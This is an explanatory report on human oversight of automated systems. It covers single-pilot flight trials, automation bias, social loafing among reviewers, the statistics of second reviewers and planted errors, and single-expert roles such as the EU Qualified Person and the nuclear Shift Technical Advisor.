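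Sensors can't yet match a second pilot at noticing incapacitation. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, and electrodes can record the heart or brain, but settings sensitive enough to react in time produce many false alarms. Privacy law may also prevent airlines from using such data. Boeing has a simpler system that displays a warning when the pilot hasn't touched certain controls for a set time, but in cruise a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch them. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but a collapsed pilot would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

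Better technology could solve much of this problem if the aircraft could detect the incapacitation, wake the resting pilot and fly safely in the meantime. A healthy, alert pilot who means harm would be harder to guard against. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit deliberately crashed his aircraft, an extreme failure of fitting intentions. Medical checks offer limited protection, because pilots who fear losing their licence hide mental health problems.

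### Fatigue and drowsiness

Four of the five captains who flew the A320 simulator alone reported high fatigue (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). Several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One captain, whose solo stretch was cut short, said he would probably have ended it soon anyway because he was getting so tired.

The participants had slept an average of 3.6 hours before they arrived, and they could not have coffee or food during the flight. The researchers had no two-pilot comparison, so they could not separate the effect of being alone from that of the early start. But one captain's fatigue fell after his colleague returned, which he attributed partly to having company again.

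Two-pilot crews get tired too. Many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep on duty or had seen a colleague do so. European guidance already allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Hilditch et al. (2020) studied 239 flights at a long-haul airline and found that pilots took such naps on 46 percent of them. Under the manufacturers' proposal, one pilot would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes, about three times the current 45-minute limit.

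An eyelid camera may eventually detect drowsiness reliably, but a tired pilot alerted by it could only carry on or wake their resting colleague. Shorter turns on duty would help more and require no new technology. On a long single-pilot flight, nobody could take the next turn, so fatigue is mainly a consequence of relying on one person.

### Sleep inertia

People think less clearly for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. If something goes wrong during eMCO, the pilot who comes to help may be in this state.

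In three of the A320 crews, the captain had to wake the co-pilot early, and an engine caught fire about four minutes later. These crews released the first fire extinguisher after an average of 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0 minutes for the two crews whose co-pilot had been awake for an hour. But one of the three woken co-pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs. The co-pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had woken from light sleep in the morning, and waking from deep sleep at night would probably be harder.

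The A350 experiment tested a rule meant to deal with this, which required captains to wait 15 minutes after being called before acting or joining in decisions. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports that captains broke the rule in 11 of the 18 flights, usually to help with calculations or decisions. Participants said a fixed wait felt artificial and would not work on real flights. These captains had not slept, but pilots in the A320 experiment, where the co-pilots did sleep, had similar doubts about a 20-minute wait. Several pilots wanted to judge their own readiness, although people who have just woken up tend to overestimate it.

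Obeying the rule also had a drawback. After the hydraulic failures, one co-pilot kept flying towards Iceland, away from the British airports, while he waited for the captain to return to duty. During that time, the aircraft's warning system was showing an instruction to land as soon as possible.

Automation can give the crew time to recover, for example through an autopilot that keeps working after a major failure or an automatic descent when the cabin loses pressure. But if pressure drops suddenly at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask in that time. Relying on a sleeping pilot as the reserve creates the problem of sleep inertia, which a flight with only one pilot avoids because it has no reserve.

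### The missing cross-check

Airline pilots routinely check each other's actions and decisions. In eight of the 18 A350 flights, the co-pilot chose an airport to divert to before the captain was back on duty, and the crew later changed four of those choices. One co-pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He realised this only when he explained his decision to the captain.

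Changing a decision did not always correct a mistake, since some of the airports would have been acceptable. Two pilots can also miss the same thing. Another captain, who had returned early, also chose Lisbon at first and overlooked the official notice about it. After the hydraulic failures, when both pilots were in the cockpit, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, which ruled out every nearby runway. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had left it out on purpose.

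The lone pilots' workload varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median rating for mental demand was 3 during the medical emergency and 7.9 during the hydraulic failures. Two co-pilots gave the failures a 10 and two gave them a 0. Several participants said that the A350's automation made the failures manageable and that they would have been much harder in an older aircraft.

Software can take over some of the checking. One busy co-pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because the aircraft sounded a warning. The researchers also suggest a system that recommends diversion airports based on the weather, the runway and any faults in the aircraft. Such a system could have flagged Lisbon, but it works best for decisions its designers anticipated. Rutten and colleagues found no existing technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's checks in general.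 A pilot who reviews their own decision may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Experiments comparing crews with individuals have tested whether a second person reliably does better.

The lone co-pilot also had to decide when to call for help. In the medical emergency, four of the nine called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early generally had less to do later. Participants said that on a real flight they might hesitate to wake a captain for what could be a false alarm. Clear rules for when to end the captain's rest would reduce the pressure on a junior pilot to wait.

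### Physiological needs

Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, and the solo stretches in the A320 experiment were planned to last two and a half hours. A pilot flying alone must also keep the seat belt fastened in case of unexpected turbulence. If that pilot urgently needs the toilet before the resting colleague has fully woken up, neither is properly able to fly. Some participants thought this could be a bigger problem than fatigue.

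Shorter turns alone at the controls would solve most of the problem for eMCO. On a flight with only one pilot, the automation would have to fly the aircraft by itself during each break. This may be technically easier than detecting a confused pilot, but it means accepting several minutes with nobody overseeing the aircraft.

### What the study concluded

For eMCO, EASA concluded that safety equivalent to today's two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", with current cockpit design as the reference and within the limits of the research. The simulator experiments were too small to show whether one pilot is safe or unsafe. All three crews with a newly woken pilot put out the fire, but with so few attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

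The manufacturers could reasonably object that the researchers looked for equivalent safety in each situation, while the test is overall safety. Pilots who sleep during the cruise might land the aircraft better, and that could outweigh a somewhat slower response to a rare emergency. The study did not settle this. Of the two co-pilots who slept through a full rest period, only one was clearly less tired than his captain afterwards. But the proposal would remove a safeguard that already works, so it is fair to expect the manufacturers to supply the evidence. Green wants government agencies to meet a similar burden of proof before they rely on human oversight of an algorithm.

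The separate report on SiPO found that several significant problems remain. Near the ground, the aircraft would have to detect almost instantly that the pilot was incapacitated, then land itself or abandon the take-off. Some small aircraft can already land automatically if the pilot collapses. Rutten and colleagues conclude that an airliner with one pilot would in practice need to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor it and step in for unforeseen decisions, which is close to the job that Bainbridge called impossible.

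Regulators accept a higher risk when fewer people are on board, so the small aircraft that already fly with one pilot don't show whether one pilot can safely supervise an airliner. A second pilot on the ground could help, but assigning one to every flight would not reduce the number of pilots needed. Ground pilots who each looked after several flights could face long periods of boredom followed by sudden emergencies, and they would depend on a secure radio link.

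### What happens next

Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the result was expected, because EASA had said in January 2025 that cockpits would need to change first. EASA is now concentrating its rule-making on a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. Manufacturers will have to prove the technology's benefits on normal two-pilot flights before EASA considers using it to reduce the crew. Two-pilot flights are a better test because the airline can compare what the sensors detect with what the other pilot notices, and that pilot can take over if the sensors miss something.

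Pilots' unions have opposed the idea for years. ALPA, a North American union, published *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* in 2019. Participants in the A320 experiment raised a longer-term problem with training. Junior pilots learn from experienced colleagues during quiet hours in the cockpit, and they would have fewer of those hours together if one of them was usually asleep.

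## Whether a second reviewer catches what the first one misses

The European study of single-pilot flying did not settle how much a second pilot adds. Skitka had 144 students fly, 48 alone and the rest in 48 crews of two, on the simulator she had used to test a monitoring aid. In each crew, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot also had to watch the gauges and the map, while solving multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

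The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 percent) and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. If each crew member had missed 31 percent independently, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

Skitka also varied the training. Participants who were told that they *could* check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average, and those who were told that they *must* check followed 3.31. A third group learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes, and followed 2.59. Only this third kind of training clearly helped, and it did not help participants catch the events that the aid failed to announce. When the aid announces nothing, even a trained person has no instruction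 to prompt a check. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

Another of Skitka's studies helps explain why the crews did so badly. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. The students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges, in which case adding a second person who doesn't look at them either wouldn't help.

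The participants were students again, and the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, so a trained crew might do better. A parallel NASA study found that crews of professional pilots made the same kinds of error. It shows that two pilots can both miss a problem, but it doesn't show whether the second one helps because, as Skitka points out, it had no equivalent group of pilots working alone. Later researchers have still cited it as evidence that crews do no better than individuals.

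### People try less hard when they share a task

Social loafing is psychologists' term for the drop in a person's effort when responsibility for a task is shared. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. Her own experiment counted the crews' errors but did not measure how hard each member looked, so it could not show whether loafing was the cause.

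Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured effort directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. Alongside two other tasks, they had 144 chances to check an automated system's diagnosis by clicking to reveal the raw data. Some worked alone, while others had a partner at the next workstation who had the same checks to do, and knew that only the pair's combined performance counted.

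People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, compared with 85 for people with a partner. Together, the two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person did alone. Two people choosing their checks independently would have covered about 137 at the solo rate. At the lower rate, they would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the real pairs did. So the pairs lost most of their advantage because each person did less, not because both checked the same diagnoses.

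The loss also grew with time. Pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes, but then people working alone began to check more while those with partners checked less.

In two experiments that Cymek reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring found 25 percent fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Participants in other pairs, who expected feedback on their own performance afterwards, checked about as much as people working alone, and these pairs did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had earlier found, in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), that the promise of individual feedback reduced loafing among 46 participants. An employer can apply this easily by recording what each reviewer checked instead of only the pair's joint decision.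 But the experiments lasted about an hour, so they don't show whether the effect survives months of routine work.

### How often both people miss the same error

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction *m* of the errors. If one person's misses have nothing to do with the other's, both miss *m* × *m*, or *m*². Usually they are related, and the correlation *r* measures how closely. The general formula is:

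**share of errors that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

The formula gives *m*² when *r* is 0. When *r* is 1, the two reviewers miss exactly the same errors, so the formula gives *m*, the same as for one reviewer.

Say that a reviewer working alone misses 40 percent of errors. The table shows what a pair would miss, with and without loafing:

| | Unrelated misses (r = 0) | Related misses (r = 0.39) |
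|---|---|---|
| Each person still misses 40% | 16% | 25% |
| Each person loafs and misses 55% | 30% | 40% |

In this example, two reviewers still catch more than one if each makes less effort or if they tend to miss the same things, but the benefit disappears if both happen.

Reviewers can show a correlation of this size without conferring or copying answers, because some errors are harder to catch than others. If half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10 percent of them, and half are hard and each misses 70 percent, then each reviewer misses 40 percent overall. Two reviewers working separately would both miss 1 percent of the easy errors and 49 percent of the hard ones, or 25 percent of all errors, which gives a correlation of about 0.38.

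Now suppose the second reviewer has a different background and finds the first one's hard cases easy and the easy ones hard. Each still misses 40 percent of cases, but only 7 percent are missed by both. An organisation may therefore gain more from a second reviewer with different strengths than from a slightly better one with the same strengths.

Two reviewers' errors are most correlated when both rely on the same faulty evidence. A second or third employee who checked the arithmetic on a Robodebt notice would have approved it just as the first did.

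### Who is allowed to stop the system

We have assumed so far that either reviewer can stop the system, so an error gets through only if both miss it. An organisation could instead require both to agree before stopping it. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. Each reviewer misses 40 percent of the bad outputs and wrongly stops 5 percent of the good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

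| Who can stop an output | Bad outputs let through | Good outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 40 | 495 |
| Either of two reviewers | 16 | 965 |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 64 | 25 |

Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of bad outputs and wrongly stops a share *f* of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either person can stop an output, the miss rate is *m*² and the false-alarm rate is 2*f* − *f*². If both must agree to stop it, the rates are 2*m* − *m*² and *f*², so adding a second person under this rule makes the system less likely to catch a bad output. The differences between the rules shrink if the two reviewers' mistakes have a correlation of 0.39, for both misses and false alarms. The system then lets through 25 bad outputs and stops about 780 good ones when either person can stop an output, compared with 55 and about 210 when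 both must agree.

The two rules are easy to confuse because "both must agree" can apply to acting or to stopping. If two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile, either can prevent the launch. The AI Act's two-person rule for face matches works the same way, since one reviewer's refusal blocks action on the match.

The rules also create very different amounts of work. In the example, the first reviewer stops 555 outputs and lets through 9,445. If either reviewer may stop an output, the second must review all 9,445. If both must agree to stop it, the second reviews only the 555. The smaller workload is a reason to require a second signature only for overrides, as Allegheny County did for cases labelled "mandatory". Such a rule prevents some unjustified overrides, but it can't catch a machine error that the first reviewer accepted.

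### Checking one after the other

Two people can check in parallel, as two pilots do when they monitor the same autopilot, or in sequence, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. A sequential review is called blind if the second reviewer does not see the first one's answer.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants in a simulated chemical plant checked the quality of products while doing two other tasks. When the review was blind, neither the first nor the second person loafed. When the second person could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and found fewer defects. They did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

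The 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 noisy images, designed to look like mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. In the blind version, people working alone found 40 percent of the targets and pairs found 71 percent. Each member of a pair missed roughly half the targets, and both missed 29 percent. With these rates, the formula above gives a correlation of only about 0.07.

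Real pairs probably won't do this well. The targets were all the same letter in random places, so one person's miss gave little indication of what the other would miss, whereas real errors vary more in difficulty. Pairs also raised more false alarms than individuals, an average of 3.0 against 1.6. They spent a combined 15 seconds on each image, while individuals spent 8, so the experiment doesn't show whether one person with twice the time would have done as well.

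In the non-blind version, second reviewers saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were scripted. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the images, but none of the nine targets in the last quarter was marked. Second reviewers found an average of 3.05 of these nine, compared with 3.21 for people working alone, so relying on a good partner had done little harm. Cymek suggests that people loaf less when they have no other task.

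Hospital evidence is less encouraging. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, describes observations in which nurses double-checked medication more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most, something the first nurse had said or done influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose directly with the original order, and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards.

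*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) supports this advice. In the experiment, 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Because everyone worked in pairs, the experiment does not show how much a second person adds. People were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse them, so double-checking a dose against a written order may be easier than double-checking a judgement.

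The first reviewer can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people inspect boards for defects. On five occasions late in the task, those who worked with a robot found an average of 3.3 defects, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Those with the robot still searched the boards but seem to have paid less attention.

Blind review also allows an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are 75 in total. Together the two found 70, which leaves about five. The number missed is probably higher, because errors that one person misses tend to be hard for the other as well. The calculation doesn't work if the second reviewer has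 seen the first one's list.

### Planted test cases

People often miss things they rarely encounter, even when they are looking for them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It is a problem in breast screening, where only about three to five women in 1,000 have cancer, and in baggage screening, where real weapons are rarer still. The fake weapons that airports use to test screeners also help counter this effect, because screeners who regularly find something are more likely to notice a real threat.

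Planted errors can also measure the correlation between two reviewers' misses. Suppose an organisation gives two people the same 200 errors. The first misses 60, the second misses 70, and both miss 35. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 21. The correlation is about 0.3, and the second reviewer has reduced the number missed from 60 to 35. If a colleague from another department misses 80 of the 200 but only 20 of the 60 that the first reviewer missed, that colleague is a better second reviewer, despite missing more errors overall.

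When the second reviewer can see the first one's decision, the organisation should also plant errors that the first reviewer appears to have approved. Cymek did much the same by leaving the last nine targets unmarked. A second reviewer who goes along with the first will miss nearly all of the planted errors. They also let the organisation score each reviewer separately, which can provide the individual feedback that prevented loafing in the 2018 experiments.

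### Why more guards can mean less security

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Engineers create redundancy by giving several components the same job, so that one can work when another fails. But guards, unlike components, know about one another and may leave the work to their colleagues. Each new guard might also be secretly working with the attackers. And an organisation that feels better protected may take greater risks.

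Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines Sagan's illustration of the shirking problem. A single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each addition lowers effectiveness by a fixed proportion, such as 15 or 5 percent of its current level. The choice makes a large difference to the chance that at least one guard succeeds:

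| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition removes 15% | Each addition removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, adding a second guard improves security, which starts to fall only with the third. Nobody had published data on how strong the effect is, so these numbers show only what could happen. Bunn adds that more guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. A larger force can also keep two people present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe, or three, as Russia's nuclear weapons guards do.

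Bunn proposes settling the question with mock attacks, in which guards and pretend attackers fight with harmless weapons. Planted errors test reviewers in the same way and are much cheaper to repeat. An organisation can try one, two and three reviewers on the same planted errors and see when adding another stops helping.

### When a second reviewer is worth having

Cymek concludes that a second reviewer is most useful when individuals perform far below the level required, when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and when the reviewers have no competing tasks. Skitka's co-pilots had a competing task, and so do many people who oversee automated systems.

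A second review can take a lot of time and stop many good outputs. In the example with 10,000 outputs and a correlation of 0.39, a second person who can stop any output catches 15 more bad ones. At five minutes each, reviewing the 9,445 outputs that the first person let through takes about 790 hours, or more than 50 hours for each additional bad output caught. The pair also stops nearly 300 more good outputs than the first person alone. That may be worthwhile if a bad output could kill a patient, but not if it means a wrong refund of $20.

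If the organisation can't hire more staff, reviewing everything twice gives each person about half as much time per case. People who are already rushing would then miss more, and the pair could do worse than one unhurried reviewer. It would be better to send only the most dangerous cases to a second person, or to fix whatever is distracting the first.

Before adding a second reviewer, the organisation should ask what that person could see that the first can't. For the school in Minab, that would have been a recent satellite image instead of the old target list.

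## Arguments for and against one expert as the final check

A second reviewer can add very little, so an organisation may prefer to give the final check to one expert. Whether that is wise depends on what the expert has to do.

### Three jobs for one expert

Suppose a city uses a program to decide who gets housing benefit, and employs an engineer who understands the program better than anyone else. The city could make her the final check in three ways.

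She could decide alone. The program sends her every refusal, and no refusal takes effect until she has approved it on her own judgement.

The engineer could sign off on work that other people have checked. Before a new version of the program goes live, testers run it on old cases, lawyers compare its rules with the benefit regulations, and caseworkers try it on difficult applications. The engineer reads their results, and the city uses the new version only if she signs off.

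The expert could also have the power to stop the system at any moment. It would then run without needing her approval.

These jobs take very different amounts of time. If the program proposes 2,000 refusals a week and each needs five minutes, just deciding them takes 167 hours a week, which is more than four people's work. Reading the test results for a monthly update might take two days. If she has a stop button, she may have no reason to press it for months, but she still has to notice when something goes wrong.

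### The case for one expert

The first premise is that one named person is answerable. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture says it is central to the "social covenant" that somebody is accountable for what a business does to people. A tenant who loses her benefit can ask the engineer to explain, whereas committee members can each blame the others. But naming the engineer does little for the tenant if the engineer had no real control over the decision. The engineer can also be accountable without doing all the checking herself. Accountability best suits the role of signatory, because a signatory can demand test results and refuse to sign until she gets them. An engineer who decides alone can answer for a refusal only if she had time to read the file, and one who holds a stop button can answer for leaving the program running only if somebody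 made sure she heard about its faults.

A second premise is that people make less effort when they share responsibility, as the experiments on social loafing found. An engineer who decides alone has no colleague to leave the work to. But an employer can keep a team and reduce loafing by recording what each member checks. The premise gives little support for having one engineer sign, since a signatory can leave the work to a whole department. The city could let anyone press the button that stops the system but make the engineer responsible for doing so. Otherwise five people might see a fault and each assume that another has acted.

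Third, few people understand a large system deeply, and those who don't may approve decisions without being able to check them. Petrov doubted the missile alarm partly because he knew the satellite system's flaws. But if expertise is scarce, the city would do better to have the engineer sign off on new versions or decide when the program is malfunctioning than to have her review 2,000 refusals a week, most of them routine. Scarcity is also a reason to train a second person soon, because if only the engineer understands the program, the city has no check when she resigns.

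The last premise is that one person decides faster. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched off. One pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

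Flight 447 needed one person clearly in command, but that person could still have had a colleague to check the instruments. Speed also matters only when delay does harm. A tenant would rather wait two days for a correct decision than get a wrong refusal at once, so speed is a weak reason to let one expert decide alone or sign the decisions. It is a very strong reason to let one expert stop a dangerous system, because a committee may not be able to meet in time. The city can let the engineer stop the program by herself and require several people to agree before it restarts. Even then, a mistaken stop can do harm. If the same program also pays the benefit, halting it on the last day of the month could leave thousands of tenants without money for rent.

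### The case against one expert

No single person is likely to know the technology, the field of use, the law and the people affected. The engineer may know exactly why the program refused an application, but not that a court has changed the meaning of "household" or that seasonal workers often have no recent payslips. If 100 errors were split evenly among those four areas, and she caught 80 percent of the technical ones and 20 percent of the others, she would find 35. Four specialists who each caught 80 percent in their own area and nothing elsewhere would find 80. She could ask for advice, but if she decides alone, she has to recognise which cases need it. This is less of a problem if her role is to sign off, because specialists then report to her routinely, though she needs to know enough about each area to recognise a poor report. If she has the power to stop the system, she can act on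 other people's warnings, provided they know whom to call.

She also can't keep pace with a busy system or always be present. One expert can't make every decision in most large systems, by the same calculation that showed how few doctors Cigna had for its denials. Presence matters more for stopping a system than for approving decisions, which can usually wait until she is back at work. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks covers 1,840 of them, so a post that is always staffed needs about five people. The organisation then has five experts, and must make sure that the one on duty at 4 a.m. is as good as the others. It could instead run the system only while she is at work, which is reasonable for benefit decisions but impossible for a power station.

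An employee can be pressured without being threatened. For example, the city's finance director may want the new version before the budget vote and may also decide the engineer's salary. The EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves to be right. Adding colleagues doesn't help much if they all report to the same director. Protection from dismissal and direct access to an outside regulator would help more. Pressure probably affects decisions to stop a system most, because people immediately see the disruption a halt causes but not the harm it prevents. A signatory is in a stronger position because the new version stays out of use until she signs.

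An expert who built the system may share its mistaken assumptions. If the engineer assumed that people earn about the same every month, she may have written that assumption into the program and then tested the program on people with steady wages. This objection is serious whether she decides alone or signs. But a builder also recognises some faults sooner than any outsider would, which is valuable when a system has to be stopped quickly. The city can keep that knowledge by having her explain the program to a signatory who didn't build it.

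Finally, nobody checks the engineer's own work. If she misses three errors in ten, neither she nor the city will know. Planted errors and a blind second review of a sample would reveal her miss rate, but other people have to run these tests and report the results to someone other than her. She can still make the final decision in each case. The auditors may need checking too, and there is no final answer to who should do it, but another check is worth having as long as it finds enough errors to justify its cost. If the engineer has the power to stop the system, she also needs drills in using it, since otherwise the first test of whether she will do so could be a real emergency.

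### The Qualified Person in medicine manufacture

Under EU law, a manufacturer can't put a batch of medicine on the market until one person, called a Qualified Person, has certified it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, explains how certification works.

*The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* reports that the Qualified Person must personally ensure that a short list of duties is fulfilled before certifying a batch. The annex lists 21 further responsibilities, such as making sure that the starting materials meet the requirements and that the supply chain is known. The Qualified Person can delegate the work these involve and rely on the company's quality management system, but should have continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded".

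In practice, a Qualified Person relies on evidence from other staff and doesn't watch the tablets being pressed. If a laboratory test finds slightly too little of the active ingredient in one sample, production staff record what happened on the line, the laboratory investigates its own result, and the quality department reports whether the rest of the batch is affected. The Qualified Person then judges whether this evidence is good enough. Certification is separate from release, the later step of making the batch available for sale, which somebody else may carry out. NSF-DBA, a pharmaceutical consultancy, calls this an important clarification because some national authorities had insisted that the Qualified Person do both.

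The EU's main medicines law, Directive 2001/83/EC, normally requires Qualified Persons to have a university degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, plus two years of practical experience. According to the passage of the annex that NSF-DBA quotes, they must also have detailed knowledge of the steps for which they take responsibility, and should be able to show that they know the type of product, how the factory makes it, and recent changes in technology and in the rules.

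The arrangement addresses several of the objections to a single expert. Specialists supply most of the knowledge, and the batch stays in the warehouse until the Qualified Person signs, so they can resist a hurried manager by waiting. Government inspectors also check the Qualified Person's work. In MHRA's *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017), an inspector for the British medicines regulator says that the job includes inspecting the sites that certify batches. But the Qualified Person usually works for the manufacturer or under contract to it, so some pressure remains.

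How well this works is hard to establish. Figures on how many faulty batches Qualified Persons stop don't seem to have been published, and product recalls cover only the faults they missed. Every manufacturer in the EU needs a Qualified Person, so the EU has no comparison group. In the United States, a company's quality control unit approves or rejects each batch, and the law doesn't require one named certifier. But many factories supply both markets, and too much else differs for a simple comparison. The long use of the Qualified Person shows that an industry can run on one expert's signature, but not that the signature prevents more harm than a department's approval would.

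Medicines are also easier to certify than most automated decisions. The tablets in a batch are meant to be identical, so the laboratory can learn a lot about the rest from a few samples, and the product's licence specifies what they must contain. A reviewer who finds that one tenant was correctly refused learns little about whether the next refusal is correct. For the city's program, the equivalent of certifying a batch would be certifying a new version of the software, and somebody would still have to look at individual cases.

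### The Shift Technical Advisor in nuclear plants

The United States tried a different arrangement after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve in one of its reactors jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Elish reports that the control room had no direct gauge for the amount of water. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

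The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concluded that the operators needed an engineer nearby. It required every plant to have a Shift Technical Advisor on duty to help the shift supervisor understand an emergency. The advisor needed a bachelor's degree in engineering or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The NRC also wanted people with engineering skills on site to study the plant's operating experience.

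The advisor advises the shift supervisor, who stays in command. This separates knowledge from authority, unlike arrangements in which the expert decides alone, signs off or has the power to stop. The NRC meant the advisor role to be temporary, until supervisors had better qualifications and control rooms had better displays.

By 1984 the NRC was ready to let plants give both jobs to one person. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the option, but three members differed over the role in comments added to *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984). Harold Lewis preferred to merge the two jobs. David Ward wanted supervisors to have engineering degrees, because he thought a separate engineer would be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. He added that an engineering team always on call at the site could give deeper support than one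 person.

Jesse Ebersole disagreed, believing that an independent view from a third person would have prevented the 1982 crash of an airliner into Washington's 14th Street bridge. That example also gives Ward some support, because a second opinion had already changed nothing. The co-pilot remarked during take-off that the engine readings looked wrong, but the captain carried on. A third person might have persuaded him or been ignored as well. Ebersole also admitted that some new advisors were so inexperienced that they could do more harm than good.

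The NRC's *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1986) encouraged plants to merge the roles, with the shift supervisor eventually holding both. It called for any separate advisor to work the same shifts as the crew, read the plant's logs and attend handovers. An engineer who arrives only after an alarm understands the physics but doesn't know which pump was already out for repair.

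Some plants didn't follow this advice. According to NRC's *Issue 175*, regulators found in 1993 that at 20 of the 79 sites with a separate advisor, the advisor was only on call. The NRC doubted that these advisors knew enough about the current state of their plants. Other plants gave the advisor an extra job during an emergency, such as leading the fire brigade. A fire could then take the advisor away when the supervisor most needed help. The NRC issued warnings but didn't add a new requirement.

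The evidence that the post works is mostly opinion. In 1989 the NRC called it a "worthwhile addition" to the crew, but it did not publish a count of accidents that advisors had helped prevent. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to good practices for the selection, training, and qualification* says that many of the department's nuclear facilities adopted the post, although the department required it only at its Category A reactors. Their managers presumably found it useful, which is modest evidence in its favour.

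Newer plants may not need a Shift Technical Advisor. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), in force since 29 April 2026, adds a voluntary new route to a licence. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that this route lets companies base their operator staffing on an analysis of their own plant. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires a plan for making engineering expertise available to the crew in all plant conditions. Whoever provides that expertise must have a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence, and must be familiar with the plant. The rule doesn't name a Shift Technical Advisor, so a company might propose a team on call, much as Ward suggested. The NRC must approve the plan, and it would have good reason to ask how an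 on-call team would avoid the ignorance that worried the agency in 1993.

### The moral crumple zone

Three Mile Island also shows that the person nearest the controls can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

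Less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it mainly on human error. The operators had made mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny, but managers had known for weeks that the pipe filters kept clogging and chose not to shut the reactor down. Two days before the accident, workers had left valves on the backup water supply closed after a test, and no light in the control room showed that they were closed. The early coverage put most of the blame on operators who were responsible for only some of what happened.

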